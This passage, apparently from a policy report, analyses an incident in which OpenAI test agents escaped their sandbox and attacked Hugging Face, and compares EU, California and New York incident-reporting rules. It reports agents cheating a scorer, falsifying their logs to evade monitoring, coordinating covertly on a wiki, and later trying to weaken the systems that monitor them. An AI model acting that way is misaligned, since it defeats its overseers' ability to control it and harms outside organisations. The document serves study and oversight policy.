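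The review's weak point was its limited access to the system. OpenAI redacted some information about how it had trained the main model, and the outside team could not run that model. OpenAI told the team that its own researchers could not run it either. Restricting access to a model that has just attacked another company is prudent, but it also prevents investigators from repeating the test with one condition changed, for example without the impossible tasks, to see which cause mattered most.

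The case also exposes gaps in the framework, which Ezell and colleagues acknowledge is incomplete. It has no obvious place for the decision to let the test continue on 27 June. They cite an aviation scheme that lists poor supervision and organisational influences as causes, but their framework has no separate class for either. Messages from other agents fit under "information", though that barely describes hundreds of agents assigning one another work. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but they do not consider agents that falsify their logs.

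### What critics say is missing

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, objects that OpenAI's report omits the instructions the company gave the agents. She also found it less technical than Hugging Face's report, which was published on 29 July and included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's report quotes a short message in which one agent asks for a missing file, but Forlini notes that it omits the messages OpenAI's staff had shown at a conference earlier in August.

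The METR and Redwood report quotes many messages and describes the instructions, which told agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. It doesn't give the full wording of the instructions, so an outsider can't test whether a clearer instruction, such as permission to report a task as impossible, would have changed the result.

Neither report explains the decisions of OpenAI's staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focuses on the alerts in May and June, but OpenAI has said little about who saw them, what those people knew, or why the June test continued. Cruise's law firm was lenient, but it did establish how many employees had known about the dragging. OpenAI's continuing review may answer these questions, if the company publishes it.

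The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a coalition of 15 states, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that the state also accuses the company of ignoring warnings and misleading the public about safety. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

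According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The two numbers may not count the same thing, since a list of cases that affected other companies, for example, would omit those that stayed inside OpenAI. Even so, a difference this large makes it harder to accept OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face attack as the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", because agents had apparently left their test environments many times, even if this combination of events was rare.

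### The promised remedies and later incidents

OpenAI promised stronger isolation for risky tests and automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning during both training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also said it would define who has the authority to stop a test, which was unclear when the June alert arrived.

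OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, it found that the instructions and software around its public products could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew the details of the attack when it made the claim about monitoring. METR and Redwood did not assess either claim.

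Another remedy is to stop rewarding cheating. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found that the July test gave an agent the same failing score whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a Fortune article. Suppose success earns one point and failure none. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of cheating undetected would then average 0.1 points by cheating and none by giving up. If getting caught scored −1 instead, the average for cheating would be 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8.

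The July runs were a test, so the models would not have learned to cheat from those scores alone. They must have learned it in earlier training, and OpenAI found cases there in which it had rewarded cheating. It has promised to train models to be more honest about failure and to discourage them from exploiting weak scoring.

On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If so, detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took a week to learn about the Hugging Face incident, but stopping the run still took much longer than the new procedure allows. OpenAI had said in August that it was working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered an alert.

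At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. It also suspended training of its most advanced systems that autumn. In October, it reported two more incidents in which agents had tried to weaken the systems that monitor them, according to t3n's *Sicherheitsvorfall bei OpenAI* (2026).

These cases show that the remedies had not solved the problem by the autumn. It is unclear whether the problem was getting worse, because closer monitoring finds incidents that would previously have gone unnoticed, and OpenAI has not published how many test and training runs these cases came from. Other companies' agents have also broken into outside systems during tests, and Fortune counts more than 100 such incidents across the industry. Outsiders know about most of them only from what the companies reported, either by choice or because the law required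 it.

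## Laws that require monitoring plans and incident reports

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Union's AI Office, but officials in California, the company's home state, concluded that it did not have to report anything there. The two governments define a reportable incident differently. The EU's AI Act will also require vendors of some systems to plan, before they sell a product, how they will look for its failures afterwards.

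### The monitoring plan in Article 72

The AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 requires the provider (the Act's word for the vendor) to collect and analyse data on how such a system performs throughout its life, and to check that the system still meets the Act's standards for things such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. Some of the data can come from user organisations.

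The provider must base this work on a written plan, which forms part of the technical file that regulators can inspect. The plan resembles an Army collection plan in purpose but differs in most details:

| | Article 72 plan | Army-style collection plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the system still meet the Act's standards? | Whatever the command wants to learn |
| Evidence | Data on performance and, where relevant, on how the system interacts with other AI | For each question, something an observer can see or count |
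| Who collects it | The provider, with data from users and other sources | Named observers from outside the unit |
| Period | The life of the system | One exercise or deployment, with a set time for each observation |
| Who reads the results | The provider, and regulators who ask | Analysts, and other units through a shared archive |
| Who acts | The provider, which must correct a system that falls short | Commanders, who can change routines but usually not the software |

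The Article 72 plan covers the product's whole lifetime and binds the provider, the company that can change the software. Its weakness is that the provider may not see how customers use the product. In an invented example, a provider sells software that ranks job applicants, and the rankings are accurate according to its data. But at one employer, recruiters have stopped opening any application ranked below tenth, so nobody is really overseeing the software. A visitor would probably notice this within a day. The provider may never hear of it, because the employer has to pass on information only "where relevant" and the recruiters see no problem.

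A detailed template could have required providers to plan for such visits. The Act required the Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt a template by 2 February 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the binding template with guidance, and there is no clear sign that it has adopted one since. It did publish a form that month, but Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* describes it as a template for incident reports.

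### Serious incidents under Article 73

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents" to the regulator in the country where they happen. The deadline depends on the harm:

| What the incident led to, directly or indirectly | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

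These are maximum periods, counted from when the provider learns of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it establishes that the AI system caused the harm, and it can send an incomplete report first. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) explains that user organisations must also report incidents, first to the provider, because it can investigate the system, and then to the importer or distributor and the regulator.

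The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Before informing the regulator, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule helps preserve evidence that engineers can easily destroy by fixing a fault quickly, although the provider is still investigating its own product.

The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 was open for comment from 26 September to 7 November 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists early warning for regulators as one of the draft's purposes for reporting. The Act's definition of a serious incident serves that purpose poorly because it leaves out near misses, which are often the earliest warning. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry has also widely criticised the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined.

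In July 2026, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

### Duties for the most powerful models

The Act's reporting duty already applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 55, their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover. By 1 September it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*.

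The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI signed in 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". It uses the same limits of two, ten and 15 days, and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Signatories also agree to update an open case at least every four weeks and to keep their records for at least five years.

The Code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis finds three places where the Code mentions them. For example, a company must reassess its whole safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. A company may therefore have to study a near miss that it does not have to report to the AI Office.

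### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
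- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it.

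According to the California Assembly (2025), legislators narrowed an earlier version of the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and, in response to opposition, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version set its own thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final text adopts California's definition. The New York deadline and recipient in the table below come from the governor's December 2025 signing announcement.

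| | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
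| What is published | Nothing automatically | No individual reports; a yearly anonymised summary for the legislature and governor from 2027 | A yearly report |

California's form has to cover only four things: the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include the model's version, the cause or the remedy. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests. The exemption protects trade secrets and security details, but it also prevents other developers from learning from the reports. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes most of what companies write about robotaxi crashes.

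None of these governments appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California's first summary may show whether companies are complying, though a low number of reports could mean few incidents, a high reporting threshold or companies that did not report.

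### The July attack under each definition

At the same hearing, on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. That is clearly right for the three categories that require harm, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the law's provision on deception applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. A lawyer could argue that the false entries in some agents' transcripts, which became public only after the hearing, were deception to get around monitoring.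 The state could reply that the agents meant to fool an automatic scorer, or that the false entries did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The office doesn't seem to have publicly explained its view of the transcripts. It later said only that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The OECD's incident monitor reached a different conclusion from California. Its entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classes the attack as an incident because a malfunctioning AI system directly led to a cyberattack that compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure.

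OpenAI reported the attack in the EU, but how far the law required it to do so is disputed. The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) notes that this exemption excludes real-world testing, and that nobody knows how it applies when a model escapes from a test that was meant to be closed. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the attack reportable but warns that future ones may not be. One reason this attack could be reportable is that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was on sale. If all of them had run on the unreleased research model, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting it. The Commission may have to settle the question, because by October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations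 (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

OpenAI's other incidents show how unclear the EU threshold is. From 11 May to 2 July, its agents used DseWiki, a German website for programmers, as a message board. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. When reporters asked about the wiki on 7 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, and several outlets wrote that it concerned the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack but not of the wiki edits. The spokesman did not name the incident in the remarks EFE quoted, so he may have meant the Hugging Face report.

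Hennis doubts that the wiki incident met the Act's definition anyway, because nobody died and posts on a dormant website are unlikely to count as serious harm to property. OpenAI also sent no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that outside researchers say its agents targeted in May. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit. Regulators might have wanted to check that account, but they first heard of the episode because outsiders had found it.

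### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026. The brief makes seven recommendations for closing such gaps. The comments after each recommendation apply it to OpenAI's incidents and are not GovAI's.

1. **Require reports of near misses.** The message board that responders found on 27 June might then have reached a regulator two weeks before the attack.
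2. **Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.** This would settle the argument about the EU's research exemption.
3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.** METR and Redwood investigated by invitation, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.
4. **Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something.** OpenAI learned that the attackers were its own agents four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.
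5. **Specify what data developers must preserve.** The transcripts that METR and Redwood received did not show when each action happened.
6. **Test "safe harbour" arrangements,** which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.** An agent escaped again on 20 September, after OpenAI had announced its remedies.

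Rules on preserving data are probably the easiest of these to justify, because they cost little compared with training a model and every later investigation depends on them. The last recommendation would do the most to turn lessons identified into lessons learned, in NATO's sense, because a regulator would check whether anything had changed. It would also demand the most of the state, which would need staff who can judge whether a retrained model behaves better.

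Support for stronger rules has grown since July. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53, and in September the company published its own framework for reporting misbehaviour. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The case against wider duties

Software companies want to keep reporting narrow. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, argued in its response to the Commission's consultation that reports should cover "genuinely serious harms" and that the rules should fit with existing laws (summarised in BSA, 2025). The cost of reporting would fall unevenly, because OpenAI can afford a reporting team but the EU's high-risk rules will also cover small firms that sell hiring software.

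A regulator can also miss important reports if it receives too many. Suppose ten companies each report 20 near misses a week, or 10,400 a year in total. Five analysts who each review two reports a day, 220 days a year, would review 2,200, about a fifth. The regulator could ask for full reports only on near misses that came close to serious harm, and for monthly totals of the rest. Companies would then decide which near misses needed a full report, so someone would need to check a sample of those counted only in the totals.

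Legal exposure is a harder problem, because a company that describes its mistakes candidly may create evidence for a lawsuit. California's complaint, for example, cites OpenAI's own count of how often the company had lost control of its agents. Another company's lawyers could therefore advise it to count such incidents less carefully.

To reassure companies, the Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop a court from reading the report. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares the statement with the EU's data-breach rules, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

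A safe harbour could offer firmer protection. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. A legislature could bar the use of reports in court, which would still let victims sue on other evidence. It could also go further and waive penalties for the event itself. In American aviation, for example, pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime. The scheme is easier to trust because NASA runs it but does not regulate pilots.

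A safe harbour would encourage companies to report incidents that a regulator has never heard of and so can't ask about. Outsiders may not find the next incident like the one at RubyGems. Critics can still object that a safe harbour rewards companies for information that the law could simply demand. The case for protection is strongest for near misses, because no victim would lose the right to compensation. It is much weaker for an attack like July's, which did real damage to Hugging Face. No safe harbour should cover a false report such as Cruise's.

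Companies can also share information without telling a government. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how members use the agreement. A warning shared this way could reach the largest developers quickly but might not reach a smaller company such as Hugging Face.

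### Military systems

The AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European army used a system like Maven and the system placed a school on a target list, the Act would not require the army or the vendor to report it. SB 53 has a narrower exclusion. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from lawful activity of the US federal government.

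Armies have good reasons not to send targeting failures to a civilian regulator, but the EU's military exclusion also affects products that civilians use. If a vendor sells the same transcription software to hospitals and to an army, the civilian product can still fall under the Act. The army could then benefit from a hospital's fault report, but if soldiers found the fault first, the Act would not require them to tell anyone.
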